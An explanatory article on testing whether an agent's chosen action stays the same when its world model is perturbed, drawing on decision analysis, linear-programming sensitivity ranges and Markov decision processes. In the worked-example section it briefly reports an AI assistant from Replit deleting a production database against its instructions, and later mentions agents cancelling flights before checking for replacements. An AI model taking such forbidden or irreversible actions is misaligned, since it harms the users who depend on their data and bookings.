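# Decision stability under model perturbation as a test of safe AI action

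## What is a stable decision, and what is the proposed safety test?

A decision is stable under model perturbation if the agent would still choose the same action after its model of the world had changed. An agent here is anything that picks actions by predicting their results, such as a scheduling program, a robot, or a language model with access to a file system. Its *world model* represents how actions lead to outcomes, with a probability for each outcome, and its *objective* is the function that scores those outcomes. The agent calculates the expected value of each available action by multiplying the score of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the results. It then takes the action with the highest expected value.

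Every world model has errors, and some lead to harm. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot whose internal state no longer includes a hidden obstacle. The model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and the robot may have too little time to stop. They add that searching for the best-scoring action can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The errors that affect an agent's behaviour are therefore not a representative sample of the errors in its model.

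In the proposed safety test, the agent, or someone checking it, alters the model in ways in which it might be wrong and recomputes the best action each time. The agent goes ahead only if the best action never changes. The test has no single founding text, but decision analysts have varied their models and recomputed the best action for decades. *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*, an early paper in the journal *Operations Research*, treats such a check as a requirement for anyone who decides by maximum expected utility. Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian approach to sensitivity analysis*, describe the traditional purpose of the exercise as "to quantify the stability of a preferred alternative to parametric variation". In that tradition a person judges what to do with the result, whereas the safety test uses a fixed rule.

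### A worked example and the formal statement

Suppose an agent has to free disk space and finds a directory that looks abandoned. It can delete the directory, archive it, or ask the owner. Let $p$ be the probability that someone still needs the files, and let the expected values be

- $10 - 100p$ for deleting,
- $6 - 20p$ for archiving,
- $2$ for asking.

Deleting is worth 10 if nobody needs the files and −90 if somebody does. Archiving saves less space, but a mistake lowers its value by 20, compared with 100 for deleting. Asking is worth 2 either way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case, in which an AI assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it.

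Deleting and archiving have equal value where $10 - 100p = 6 - 20p$, which gives $p = 0.05$. Archiving and asking have equal value at $p = 0.2$.

| $p$ | Delete | Archive | Ask | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 2 | delete |
| 0.02 | 8 | 5.6 | 2 | delete |
| 0.04 | 6 | 5.2 | 2 | delete |
| 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 2 | delete or archive |
| 0.10 | 0 | 4 | 2 | archive |
| 0.20 | −10 | 2 | 2 | archive or ask |
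| 0.30 | −20 | 0 | 2 | ask |

If the agent's estimate is 0.02 and the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.04, the decision to delete is stable because deleting is best across that whole range. The decision would be unstable if the true figure could be as high as 0.10.

In general, let $A$ be the set of available actions and $M$ the *perturbation set*, the collection of altered world models, which includes the agent's own. Write $V_m(a)$ for the expected value of action $a$ under model $m$. The decision is stable over $M$ if there is one action $a$ in $A$ such that

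$$V_m(a) \ge V_m(b) \quad \text{for every } b \in A \text{ and every } m \in M.$$

Under the *stability test*, the agent takes $a$ if such an action exists, and otherwise stops, investigates or asks. Investigating means trying to shrink $M$. For example, if the access logs ruled out every $p$ above 0.04, a decision that had failed the test would pass it. At exactly $p = 0.05$, the inequality holds for two actions at once, so the test needs a convention for ties. A strict inequality is the cautious choice. The test varies only the predictions and probabilities and keeps the objective fixed.

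The inequality compares actions within one model at a time. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, choose the action with the lowest expected loss under a working statistical model and then measure how stable that choice is. They let the model range over a neighbourhood of nearby probability distributions and plot the highest and lowest expected loss of each action as the neighbourhood grows. A crossing point, where the worst case for the chosen action meets the best case for a rival, is a warning sign, but it does not prove that the choice would change. In the directory example, let $p$ run from 0 to 0.045. The value of deleting can fall to 5.5, at $p = 0.045$, and the value of archiving can rise to 6, at $p = 0$. The two ranges overlap, but deleting is still best for every $p$ in the range. Watson and Holmes also define a pairwise version, which takes the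 difference between two actions' losses under the same distribution and so matches the inequality above.

### Four things that can stay constant

"The result did not change" can refer to the chosen action, the value obtained, the whole plan, or the verdict that the action is safe. Any of these can stay the same while the others change.

The stability test concerns the chosen action. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, explain why engineers should track it separately from a model's output. For example, Switzerland had three candidate sites for an underground nuclear waste repository, and one criterion was the probability that erosion would expose the repository within a million years. Some uncertain factors might change that probability a great deal without changing which site is best, while others might change it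 less and still lead to a different choice.

In the worked example by Straub and colleagues, three protection systems cost 13, 15 and 17 million euros, and the middle one has the lowest expected total cost once expected damage is included. The load on the system depends on a parameter with mean 7.5 and standard deviation 1. The cheapest system is best when the parameter is below about 7, and the most expensive is best when it is above about 9. A perturbation set covering one standard deviation either side of the mean runs from 6.5 to 8.5, so it includes models under which the cheapest system is best, and the choice of the middle system fails the test. Straub and colleagues also offer a graded alternative to pass or fail, the probability that learning a parameter's true value would change the decision. With thresholds at 7 and 9, that probability is a little over a third.

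The best action can stay the same while its value changes. Deleting is best at both $p = 0$ and $p = 0.04$, but its value drops from 10 to 6. Near a threshold, the best action can change with little effect on value. At $p = 0.051$, archiving is worth 4.98 and deleting 4.90, so an agent that deletes chooses the wrong action but loses only 0.08. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, object to measures that count only how likely the decision is to change, because the accompanying change in payoff is often small and such measures can then greatly overstate how sensitive a problem is.

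In an older definition, from *Stable Decision Problems* (Kadane and Chuang, 1978), stability depends only on the loss from a decision, not on how much the chosen action changes. A person makes a near-optimal choice using slightly wrong beliefs and a slightly wrong loss function, and the choice is then evaluated under another slightly wrong pair. The problem is strongly stable if the excess loss over the best available choice approaches zero as both pairs approach the original. Kadane and Chuang prove that any bounded loss function that is continuous in the unknown quantity, uniformly across decisions, gives a stable problem whatever the beliefs. Squared-error loss over the whole real line never gives a stable problem.

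The value-based definition is not obviously better for safety. At $p = 0.051$, deleting and archiving score almost the same on the objective, but only deleting can destroy the files permanently. If the objective gives too little weight to that permanent loss, the two actions differ much more in harm than in value.

A whole plan consists of a first action and a *continuation*, which is what the agent does afterwards. The first action can be stable even when the whole plan is not. Suppose the agent can read the access logs with almost no effort before it decides, and reading them is the best first action in every model in the set. In one model, a year without access proves that the files are dead, so the agent goes on to delete them. In another, the files might be used for a yearly audit, so the agent goes on to archive them.

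Judging whether an action is safe requires a standard separate from the ranking of actions. Suppose the directory's owner accepts at most a 1 in 100 chance of losing files that someone needs. Deleting is the best action at both $p = 0.005$ and $p = 0.03$, but it meets this standard at $p = 0.005$ and fails it at $p = 0.03$. Archiving keeps the files recoverable, so it meets the standard in every model from $p = 0$ to $p = 0.04$, although it is the best action in none of them. Archiving therefore has *safety invariance*, which means that it counts as safe under every model in the set, whether or not it is the best action. Decision stability does not imply safety invariance.

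### How the test differs from its neighbours

Robust optimisation also starts from a set of possible models, and uses it to choose the action. It finds each action's worst value over the set and selects the action whose worst value is highest. With $p$ between 0 and 0.10, the worst values are 0 for deleting, 4 for archiving and 2 for asking, so the robust choice is to archive. The stability test over the same set selects no action, because deleting is best at one end and archiving at the other, so the agent falls back on asking. Asking is worth only 2, while archiving would have been worth at least 4 in every model.

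A stable choice is always robust too, because an action that is at least as good as each rival in every model has a worst value at least as good as theirs. The archiving example shows that a robust choice may not be stable. Watson and Holmes prefer to choose with the working model and use the neighbourhood to check that choice. They object that the pure worst-case rule, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, "treats all situations with extreme pessimism" and disregards evidence about which states of the world are plausible.

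Resistance to altered inputs is a separate property with similar mathematics, in which the planner's inputs change instead of its model. An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, studied planners that work from camera images. They altered the images, for instance by blurring them, left the trained world model unchanged, and bounded how much the alteration could change each candidate plan's predicted cost. If the best plan's predicted cost is lower than every other plan's by more than the sum of the two plans' bounds, the planner still chooses it. An and colleagues state explicitly that this result concerns which plan the planner chooses using its model, not how well that plan works in the environment.

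*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which examines how language models choose under risk, calls stability highly desirable because behaviour should not be sensitive to task-irrelevant variation. Blurring an image of the same scene is irrelevant variation, but a change in the probability $p$ that someone needs the files is relevant to whether to delete them. An agent that learned that $p$ was 0.3 and deleted the directory anyway would be defective. A good agent's choice *should* change when its model changes enough. Passing the stability test is informative only when the choice could have changed and the plausible errors were too small to change it.

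Getting the same answer from repeated runs of the agent is weaker still, since the model hasn't changed between runs. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on a task as $(2s - 1)^2$, where $s$ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails. The researchers measure safety separately and exclude it from their overall reliability score, arguing that averaging would hide rare catastrophes.

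*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agreement as a criterion for action. In its benchmarks, a language model proposes a call to a software tool, a learned world model proposes a revision, and a rule decides whether to accept the revision. One rule accepted revisions on which repeated evaluations by the same world model sufficiently agreed. Among the revisions it accepted, the average loss of reliability relative to the original call was 68% with one language model and 78% with another. Accepting every revision gave losses of 79% and 86%, so requiring agreement helped only a little. The paper's own rule accepts a revision only if its predicted advantage exceeds a bound on the relevant model error plus an allowance for sampling noise. This rule reduced the losses to 28% and 18%.

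### Why the test attracts, and what would make it sound

The test is appealing because it does not need an exactly right model. The agent in the example does not have to know whether $p$ is 0.01 or 0.03, because it would delete the directory either way. Watson and Holmes quote the probabilist Bruno de Finetti, who thought that any opinion is only vaguely acceptable and that one should therefore also know "what happens changing in a reasonable neighbourhood the assumed initial opinion". A general measure of accuracy could not replace the test. Zhu and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small error in predicted transitions can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied actions, while some very large errors leave the value of every policy exactly right. The stability test directly examines whether errors affect the choice at hand.

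Agents also need a rule for when to hold back. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks in which one version is safe to carry out and the other contains a single change that makes acting wrong. The best of the 17 models they ran handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents cancelled a flight before discovering that no suitable replacement existed. A mechanical test that runs before an irreversible step is an attractive remedy for such failures, provided that passing it is evidence that the step is safe.

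The test is *sound* to the extent that the actions that pass it are rarely harmful:

$$\text{rate of harm among passes} = \Pr(\text{the action causes harm} \mid \text{the decision is stable over } M).$$

The probability refers to the real world, not to any model in $M$. It should be reported with the share of decisions that pass, because a test that stops every action lets no harmful ones through but is useless.

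In the directory example, suppose that the agent meets many such directories, tests each over the range 0 to 0.04, and deletes them all. If the true probability is 0.02, two deletions in a hundred destroy files that someone needs, even though the agent's estimate is right. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether a penalty of 100 reflects how much the loss matters to the owners. If the true probability is 0.3, thirty deletions in a hundred destroy needed files, but the agent's calculation and its result are the same as before because 0.3 was never in the perturbation set. *Coverage of the truth*, the condition that the true world is one of the models in the set, rules out this second case. It is a strong condition. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020), for example, builds its theory around decision makers who fear that none of the models in their set is correct.

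## How does linear programming measure how far data can change before the best plan changes?

Linear programming finds the best plan when both the score and the limits are linear, so that doubling an activity doubles what it earns and what it uses. Since the 1950s, analysts have also calculated how far the data can move before the best plan changes. Holder (2010), in *Parametric LP Analysis*, credits Gass, Saaty and Mills with starting this work in the mid-1950s, and Vanderbei (2001), in *Sensitivity and Parametric Analyses*, traces it to a 1955 paper by Gass and Saaty. In a classic 1963 book, George Dantzig described a parametric version of the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programming. The contents page of a 1964 IBM manual, *An Introduction to Linear Programming*, lists ranges for limits and profits, and a section on changing several things at once.

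A standard teaching example concerns the Wyndor Glass Company, which makes $x$ doors and $y$ windows a week. A door earns 3 and a window 5, in hundreds of dollars. Each door takes one hour at Plant 1 and three at Plant 3, and each window takes two hours at Plant 2 and two at Plant 3. The plants have 4, 12 and 18 hours available. The problem is to

$$\text{maximise } 3x + 5y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \le 4, \quad 2y \le 12, \quad 3x + 2y \le 18, \quad x, y \ge 0.$$

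Although textbooks call 3 and 5 the objective coefficients, they are estimates of what a door and a window will earn, so they belong to the world model, as do the hours. The objective that the stability test holds fixed is the aim of maximising profit.

### Corners, the basis and reduced costs

The plans that satisfy all the limits form a polygon with five corners. Plans with equal profit lie on a straight line. As that line slides towards higher profit, it last touches the polygon at a corner or along an edge that joins two corners, so we only need to compare the corners. The profit is 0 at (0, 0), 12 at (4, 0), 27 at (4, 3), 30 at (0, 6) and 36 at (2, 6), so the best plan is two doors and six windows.

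To find out how secure that answer is, write the unused hours at the three plants as *slack variables* $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$:

$$x + s_1 = 4, \qquad 2y + s_2 = 12, \qquad 3x + 2y + s_3 = 18.$$

There are three equations and five variables. Setting two variables to zero fixes the other three, and every corner arises in this way. The *basis* is the set of three variables that may be nonzero. At (2, 6) it consists of $x$, $y$ and $s_1$. Plant 1 has two spare hours, while the plan uses every hour at Plants 2 and 3, so those two limits are *binding*. Solving the equations for the basis variables gives

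$$x = 2 + \tfrac{1}{3}s_2 - \tfrac{1}{3}s_3, \qquad y = 6 - \tfrac{1}{2}s_2, \qquad s_1 = 2 - \tfrac{1}{3}s_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}s_3,$$

and putting these into the profit gives

$$3x + 5y = 36 - 1.5\,s_2 - s_3.$$

Each idle hour at Plant 2 lowers profit by 1.5, and each idle hour at Plant 3 lowers it by 1. These numbers are *reduced costs*, the profit lost per unit when a variable outside the basis rises from zero. Neither number is negative and idle hours cannot be negative, so no other plan earns more than 36, which proves that (2, 6) is optimal without checking the other corners. The same numbers are also *shadow prices*, the value of one more hour at each plant.

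Reduced costs also explain why a plan leaves an activity out. In an example from *Analyzing Solutions*, a chapter by the optimisation software maker LINDO, an electronics firm considers adding a video recorder that would earn 47 dollars. Each recorder would use one unit of assembly-line capacity, with a shadow price of 5 dollars, and three hours of labour at 15 dollars an hour. Those resources are worth 50 dollars, 3 more than the recorder would earn, so its reduced cost is 3 dollars and its profit would have to reach 50 before it was worth making.

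The choice between deleting, archiving and asking about an abandoned directory fits the same framework. Give each action a weight, require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, and maximise the weighted sum of expected values. Each corner puts all the weight on one action, and the reduced cost of any other action is the amount by which its value falls short. If $p$ is the probability that someone still needs the files, then the reduced costs when the agent deletes are

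- $(10 - 100p) - (6 - 20p) = 4 - 80p$ for archiving,
- $(10 - 100p) - 2 = 8 - 100p$ for asking.

At $p = 0.02$ they are 2.4 and 6. The smaller is the *action gap*, the difference in estimated value between the best action and the second best. Both stay non-negative up to the threshold found earlier, $p = 0.05$.

### How far one profit can move

Now replace the profits 3 and 5 by unknowns $c_x$ and $c_y$. At the same corner, the total profit becomes

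$$2c_x + 6c_y - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}c_y - \tfrac{1}{3}c_x\right)s_2 - \tfrac{1}{3}c_x\,s_3.$$

The plan stays optimal as long as both reduced costs are non-negative, which means

$$c_x \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad 3c_y \ge 2c_x.$$

The best plan stays optimal for any door profit from 0 to 7.5 if the window profit is held at 5. It also stays optimal for any window profit of 2 or more if the door profit is held at 3. These intervals are the *optimality ranges* of the two coefficients.

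Jensen and Bard, in *Sensitivity Analysis*, derive the general formula. Let $\bar{c}_q$ be the reduced cost of a variable $q$ outside the basis, and let $\bar{a}_{iq}$ be the amount by which basis variable $i$ falls when $q$ rises by one unit. If the coefficient of variable $i$ changes by $\delta$, each reduced cost becomes $\bar{c}_q + \delta\,\bar{a}_{iq}$, and all of them stay non-negative when

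$$\max_{q:\ \bar{a}_{iq} > 0} \frac{-\bar{c}_q}{\bar{a}_{iq}} \;\le\; \delta \;\le\; \min_{q:\ \bar{a}_{iq} < 0} \frac{-\bar{c}_q}{\bar{a}_{iq}}.$$

For doors, the lower bound on the change in the coefficient is $-1/\tfrac{1}{3} = -3$ and the upper bound is $-1.5/(-\tfrac{1}{3}) = 4.5$, which again gives a range of 0 to 7.5. The coefficient of an activity that the plan leaves out affects only that activity's reduced cost. Such a coefficient has an upper limit, like the video recorder's 50 dollars, but no lower limit.

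*What-if Analysis in LP Models*, a US Military Academy course reading, also explains the ranges geometrically, using the slope of the equal-profit line, $-c_x/c_y$. The plan stays optimal while this slope lies between the slopes of the two binding limits, $-\tfrac{3}{2}$ and 0. Arsham warns in *LP Sensitivity Regions* that this popular shortcut works only if the coefficients do not change sign.

As with the directory, the same choice can have very different values. Making two doors and six windows earns 30 when the profit per door is 0, and 45 when it is 7.5.

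### How far a limit can move

Suppose that Plant 3 has $b$ hours instead of 18, and keep the same basis. Then

$$y = 6, \qquad x = \frac{b - 12}{3}, \qquad s_1 = 4 - \frac{b - 12}{3}.$$

The reduced costs do not depend on $b$, so they remain non-negative. The basis stays optimal as long as these three values are also non-negative, which holds for $b$ from 12 to 24. The plan still changes over that range, with the number of doors rising from 0 to 4 and the profit from 30 to 42.

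The best plan can change even when the basis does not, which matters to anyone who acts on the old plan. Making two doors and six windows takes 18 hours at Plant 3. If only 15 hours are available, the basis stays the same, but the old plan is impossible and the best plan is one door and six windows. If 24 hours are available, the old plan is still possible but earns 36 when the factory could earn 42. The Plant 1 limit isn't binding, so the best plan stays the same for any limit of 2 hours or more.

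Between 12 and 24 hours, the best plan always follows the same rule, which is to make as many windows as Plant 2 allows and then use the remaining time at Plant 3 for doors. An agent that learns the true number of hours before it acts can follow this rule and do as well as possible, but one that must commit to a plan beforehand has no such assurance. Higle and Wallace, in *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming*, argue that sensitivity analysis has shortcomings when data are uncertain.

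Errors in resource use can be worse. Suppose a door takes $a$ hours at Plant 3 instead of 3. The same basis then gives $x = 6/a$ and remains optimal for every $a$ of 1.5 or more. But at $a = 4$, the old plan needs 20 hours and the plant has only 18. At $a = 2$, the old plan still fits, and the USMA reading calls it valid, meaning feasible. It is no longer optimal, because three doors and six windows would now earn 39. In the stability test, "the same action" has to mean the same numbers of doors and windows, so an unchanged basis is not enough to pass when limits or resource use change.

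### Changing several numbers at once

Each range is valid only if every other number stays the same. A door profit of 6 is within its range of 0 to 7.5, and a window profit of 3.5 is within its range of 2 and above, but the best plan changes if both profits take these values at once.

| Door profit | Window profit | Value of (2, 6) | Value of (4, 3) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 36 | 27 | (2, 6) |
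| 6 | 5 | 42 | 39 | (2, 6) |
| 3 | 3.5 | 27 | 22.5 | (2, 6) |
| 6 | 3.5 | 33 | 34.5 | (4, 3) |

Together, the two changes violate the joint condition $3c_y \ge 2c_x$, since $3 \times 3.5 = 10.5$ is less than $2 \times 6 = 12$. An agent that varied its estimates one at a time would pass the stability test here but still choose the wrong plan if both errors, each harmless alone, occurred together.

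The *100 percent rule*, which LINDO credits to Bradley, Hax and Magnanti (1977), is a quick check for several changes made at once. Each change is divided by the largest change allowed in that direction when nothing else moves. If these fractions add up to no more than 100%, the basis stays optimal. Raising the door profit by 3 is two thirds of the allowed 4.5, and lowering the window profit by 1.5 is half of the allowed 3. The total is 117%, so the rule doesn't guarantee that the basis stays optimal. In LINDO's own example, an electronics firm's profit falls by 3 dollars out of an allowed 5 on one product and by 10 out of an allowed 30 on another. The total is 93.3%, so the firm should keep making 60 of one and 30 of the other, although its total profit falls from 2,100 dollars to 1,620.

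The rule works because the changes that preserve the basis form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of changes in the set is also in it. The set contains the zero change and the largest allowed change to each coefficient alone. If each coefficient changes by a fraction of its largest allowed change, and the fractions add up to at most 1, the combined change is a weighted average of those changes, so it preserves the basis.

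The best plan can stay the same even when the changes fail the rule. If the door profit rises to 9 and the window profit to 7, the door profit alone uses 133% of its allowance, but (2, 6) still earns more than (4, 3), 60 compared with 57. The rise in the window profit offsets the rise in the door profit, which the rule does not take into account.

Another measure is the *maximum tolerance*, the largest percentage by which all the coefficients can be wrong at once, in any combination, without changing the optimal basis. *Tolerance Sensitivity Analysis* (Wendell and Chen, 2010) reviews thirty years of work on it. For the glass factory, the worst combination is a high door profit with a low window profit. Solving $3 \times 5(1 - \tau) = 2 \times 3(1 + \tau)$ gives a maximum tolerance of $\tau = 3/7$, or about 43%.

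Better information about one number can raise the tolerance for the rest. In Wendell and Chen's example, which has four products, the maximum tolerance is 8.47%. It rises to 12.93% if the first coefficient, estimated at 12, is known to lie between 11.5 and 12.5, and to 17.24% if it is known to be exactly 12. The calculation shows how much tolerance an agent could gain by investigating when a decision is unstable. However, Wendell and Chen note that the maximum tolerance is often at or near zero in moderate or large problems, because these tend to have several bases that are equally good or nearly so. A stability test on a problem of that size could stop the agent almost every time, even when little profit was at stake.

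For that reason, Wendell proposed in 2004 to also calculate the maximum regret, the most that the old plan could lose compared with the best one. If the factory's estimates could be off by 50%, (2, 6) might no longer be optimal, but it would earn at most 1.5 less than the best plan. In the worst case, the profit is 4.5 per door and 2.5 per window, so (2, 6) earns 24 and (4, 3) earns 25.5.

### Parametric programming and critical regions

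A range covers the values around one estimate. *Parametric programming* solves the problem for every value of a parameter and divides those values into *critical regions*. Within each region, the same basis is optimal and a single formula gives the solution. For the hours at Plant 3, there are three regions.

| Hours $b$ at Plant 3 | Doors | Windows | Profit | Value of one more hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
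| 0 to 12 | 0 | $b/2$ | $2.5b$ | 2.5 |
| 12 to 24 | $(b-12)/3$ | 6 | $b + 18$ | 1 |
| 24 or more | 4 | 6 | 42 | 0 |

When Plant 3 has few hours available, the factory makes only windows, which earn 2.5 per hour there compared with 1 for doors. Once Plant 2 is full, further hours go to doors, and at 24 hours Plant 1 is full as well. Plotted against Plant 3's hours, profit forms a series of straight segments, and an extra hour adds less profit on each segment than on the previous one.

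The same method handles several parameters. If Plant 2 has $b_2$ hours and Plant 3 has $b_3$, three regions cover all the non-negative combinations:

- If $b_3 \le b_2$, make $b_3/2$ windows and no doors.
- If $b_2 \le b_3 \le b_2 + 12$, make $b_2/2$ windows and $(b_3 - b_2)/3$ doors.
- If $b_3 \ge b_2 + 12$, make $b_2/2$ windows and 4 doors.

When the two profits vary instead, the plane of possible values divides into five wedges that meet at the origin, one for each corner of the polygon. If both profits are positive, the best plan is (2, 6) where $3c_y \ge 2c_x$ and (4, 3) where the inequality is reversed. Jensen and Bard point out that with $k$ varying coefficients, each region is a $k$-dimensional polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. The directory example has one parameter and three regions, one for each action.

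A decision based on uncertain profits is stable if the whole perturbation set lies inside the region where one plan is best. A computer can verify this for infinitely many models at once. Suppose that the door profit lies between 2 and 4 and the window profit between 4 and 6. The inequality $3c_y \ge 2c_x$ is hardest to satisfy when the window profit is lowest and the door profit is highest. Both are then 4, which gives $12 \ge 8$, so the inequality holds everywhere in the set. If the door profit could reach 6 and the window profit could fall to 3.5, the inequality would become $10.5 \ge 12$, which is false, so the decision would not be stable. This calculation always checks the worst case, which a random sample of models could miss.

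Mapping every region is sometimes impractical because, even with a single parameter, the number of different optimal solutions can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, according to ZIB's lecture slides *Sensitivity Analysis for LPs*. The stability test requires only the region around the current estimate. To follow the solution further, the method in Monteiro and Mehrotra's *A general parametric analysis approach and its implication to sensitivity analysis* (1996) alternates between two linear programs. One finds how far the parameter can go before the next breakpoint, and the other finds the slope of the optimal value beyond it.

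This analysis assumes that activities can take fractional values. AIMMS (2018), a modelling-software company, advises that shadow prices and reduced costs have very limited use when variables must be whole numbers. The analysis still works for choosing exactly one action from a list, as in the directory example, because every corner is already a whole-number solution. Plans with many linked yes-or-no decisions generally have some fractional corners.

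### When the reported range depends on the software

The calculations so far assumed that the best plan has a single basis. If more limits meet at a corner than are needed to determine it, several bases describe the same plan. This is called *degeneracy*, and a basis variable equal to zero is a sign of it.

Suppose the glass factory's lorry can carry eight items a week, which adds the limit $x + y \le 8$, with slack $s_4$. This leaves the polygon and the best plan unchanged, because adding a sixth of the Plant 2 limit to a third of the Plant 3 limit already gives $x + y \le 8$. However, three limits now pass through (2, 6), and two bases with different ranges prove it optimal. One sets $s_2$ and $s_3$ to zero, and the other sets $s_2$ and $s_4$ to zero.

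| Quantity | Basis with $s_2 = s_3 = 0$ | Basis with $s_2 = s_4 = 0$ | Range over which (2, 6) is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door profit | 0 to 7.5 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 7.5 |
| Window profit | 2 or more | 3 or more | 2 or more |
| Hours at Plant 3 | 12 to 18 | 18 or more | 18 or more |

A user whose software happened to stop at the basis with $s_2 = s_4 = 0$ would believe that the plan might change once a door earned more than 5. The shadow price of an hour at Plant 3 also depends on the basis, and is 1 in one and 0 in the other. The value 1 is correct for losing an hour, which reduces earnings by 1, and the value 0 is correct for gaining an hour, which adds nothing.

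*Sensitivity analysis in linear programming: just be careful!* (Jansen, de Jong and colleagues, 1997) described the problems that standard software can cause. *A practical approach to sensitivity analysis in linear programming under degeneracy* (Koltai and Tatay, 2011) found that most software still gave misleading information when the optimum was degenerate. *Supporting Operations Management Decisions with LP Parametric Analyses Using AIMMS* (Dimény and Koltai, 2020) gives an example from a six-month workforce plan, where the solver returned a single shadow price for the first month's demand that applied only if demand fell.

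Software makers acknowledge this problem in their documentation. MOSEK's *Sensitivity Analysis*, a manual page for a commercial solver, says that basis ranges take little computation but can be misleading. MATLAB added a sensitivity report in its 2026 release, and the report's documentation, MathWorks' *SensitivityAnalysis*, warns that some reported intervals can have zero or nearly zero width.

For uncertain profits, the error is at least in the cautious direction. If the limits have not changed and a basis remains optimal, its plan does too, so a basis range can be narrower than the plan's true range but never wider. A stability test that relied on it could raise false alarms but would not give false passes. However, Wendell and Chen cite a proof by Hladík that computing the maximum tolerance for a plan rather than a basis is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case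 in a reasonable time.

A linear program can also have more than one optimal plan. If a door earns 3 and a window 2, the equal-profit line runs parallel to the Plant 3 limit, and every plan on the edge from (2, 6) to (4, 3) earns 18. The plan the software returns depends on the algorithm, so two runs on the same model could produce different plans with the same profit. Such a decision fails the stability test if the test uses a strict inequality.

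For one-parameter ranges, the remedy is the *optimal partition*, which sorts the variables into those that are positive in at least one optimal solution and those that are zero in all of them. Every problem with an optimal solution has exactly one such partition, so the range doesn't depend on which basis the algorithm stopped at. Solving two additional linear programs gives the ends of the range. Holder shows that when the objective coefficients change, the whole set of optimal plans stays the same inside this range, which is what a test of decision stability needs. For the factory with the lorry, the partition gives a range of 0 to 7.5 for the door profit, whichever basis the software found.

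When a limit changes within the partition range, the set of optimal shadow prices stays constant, though the plan may change. Holder shows the advantage over the basis range with a small problem in which a parameter $\theta$ relaxes a limit. The optimal value is $3 - \theta$ until $\theta$ reaches 3, and 0 afterwards. The only optimal basis at $\theta = 0$ stays optimal until $\theta = 2$, where another replaces it without changing the slope of the optimal value. The basis range therefore ends at 2, while the partition range correctly continues to 3. If the current value is exactly at a breakpoint, as 18 hours at Plant 3 is once the lorry's limit is included, the partition range is a single point, and the analyst has to examine increases and decreases separately.

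Different questions call for different kinds of range. Koltai and Terlaky (2000), in *The difference between the managerial and mathematical interpretation of sensitivity analysis results*, distinguished three types: basis ranges, partition ranges, and ranges over which the same activities stay in use while their levels change. Managers want the third type, according to *Sensitivity analysis in linear optimization* (2003), because they need to know how far prices or supplies can move before they have to shut down a production line. Dimény and Koltai note that all three ranges are the same when there is no degeneracy.

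### What an optimality range certifies

A correct range for the door profit proves that (2, 6) earns at least as much as any other plan within the stated limits, for every door profit from 0 to 7.5. This proof covers only profit as the objective defines it. Suppose that making windows releases fumes that harm the neighbours, with $h$ of harm per window in the same units as profit. The objective leaves out this harm, and including it would make a window worth $5 - h$. The optimality range for windows shows that (2, 6) would still be best as long as $h$ was no more than 3. At $h = 4$, (2, 6) is worth 12 and (4, 3) is worth 15.

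An optimality range can show how large an omitted cost would have to be to change the decision, if someone has thought of the cost and it grows in proportion to an activity. Many harms do not grow proportionally. If the fumes were harmless up to four windows a week and dangerous beyond that, the problem would need a new limit, $y \le 4$, and the plan with six windows would break it. A solver without this limit would still compute a range of 0 to 7.5 for the door profit.

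## How much model error can a multi-step agent tolerate before its choice changes?

Unlike a linear program, which picks one plan from one set of data, a multi-step agent makes a series of choices, and each action affects the situation in which it makes the next choice. An error in its world model can distort a single decision once for each step the agent looks ahead.

The standard framework for such agents is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some *state*, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the possible new states, called transition probabilities, depend only on the current state and the action. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. According to Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the main difficulty is weighing immediate rewards against the risk of reaching a state from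 which good rewards are out of reach. The world model includes the transition probabilities and any estimates in the rewards, such as the cost of a missed sale.

An *action value* is the expected total reward from taking an action now and then following a given continuation. For a multi-step agent, the action gap is a difference between action values. The *horizon* $H$ is the number of steps over which rewards count.

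### Errors smaller than half the action gap

Let $\hat Q(a)$ be the agent's estimate of the value of action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the true value. Suppose no estimate is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest estimate, and $g$ the gap between the two highest estimates. If $g > 2\varepsilon$, then $a^*$ also has the highest true value.

The proof takes one line. For any other action $b$,

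$$Q(a^*) - Q(b) \;\ge\; \big(\hat Q(a^*) - \varepsilon\big) - \big(\hat Q(b) + \varepsilon\big) \;\ge\; g - 2\varepsilon \;>\; 0.$$

The agent might overestimate its favourite by $\varepsilon$ and underestimate the closest rival by the same amount, so only a gap of at least $2\varepsilon$ between the estimates guarantees that the favourite is no worse than the rival. For example, if the estimates are 5 and 4 and each could be wrong by 0.5, both true values might be 4.5. Any larger error could reverse the order.

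*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) proves this result for all states at once. After a change of at most $\varepsilon$ in the action values, the best action can differ only in states where the gap was $2\varepsilon$ or less. If action values vary continuously from state to state, the gap shrinks to zero at the boundary between states with different best actions, so the choice can change only near such boundaries. If a robot returns to its charger when its battery falls below 20%, a slightly different model might change its choice at 21% but not at 80%.

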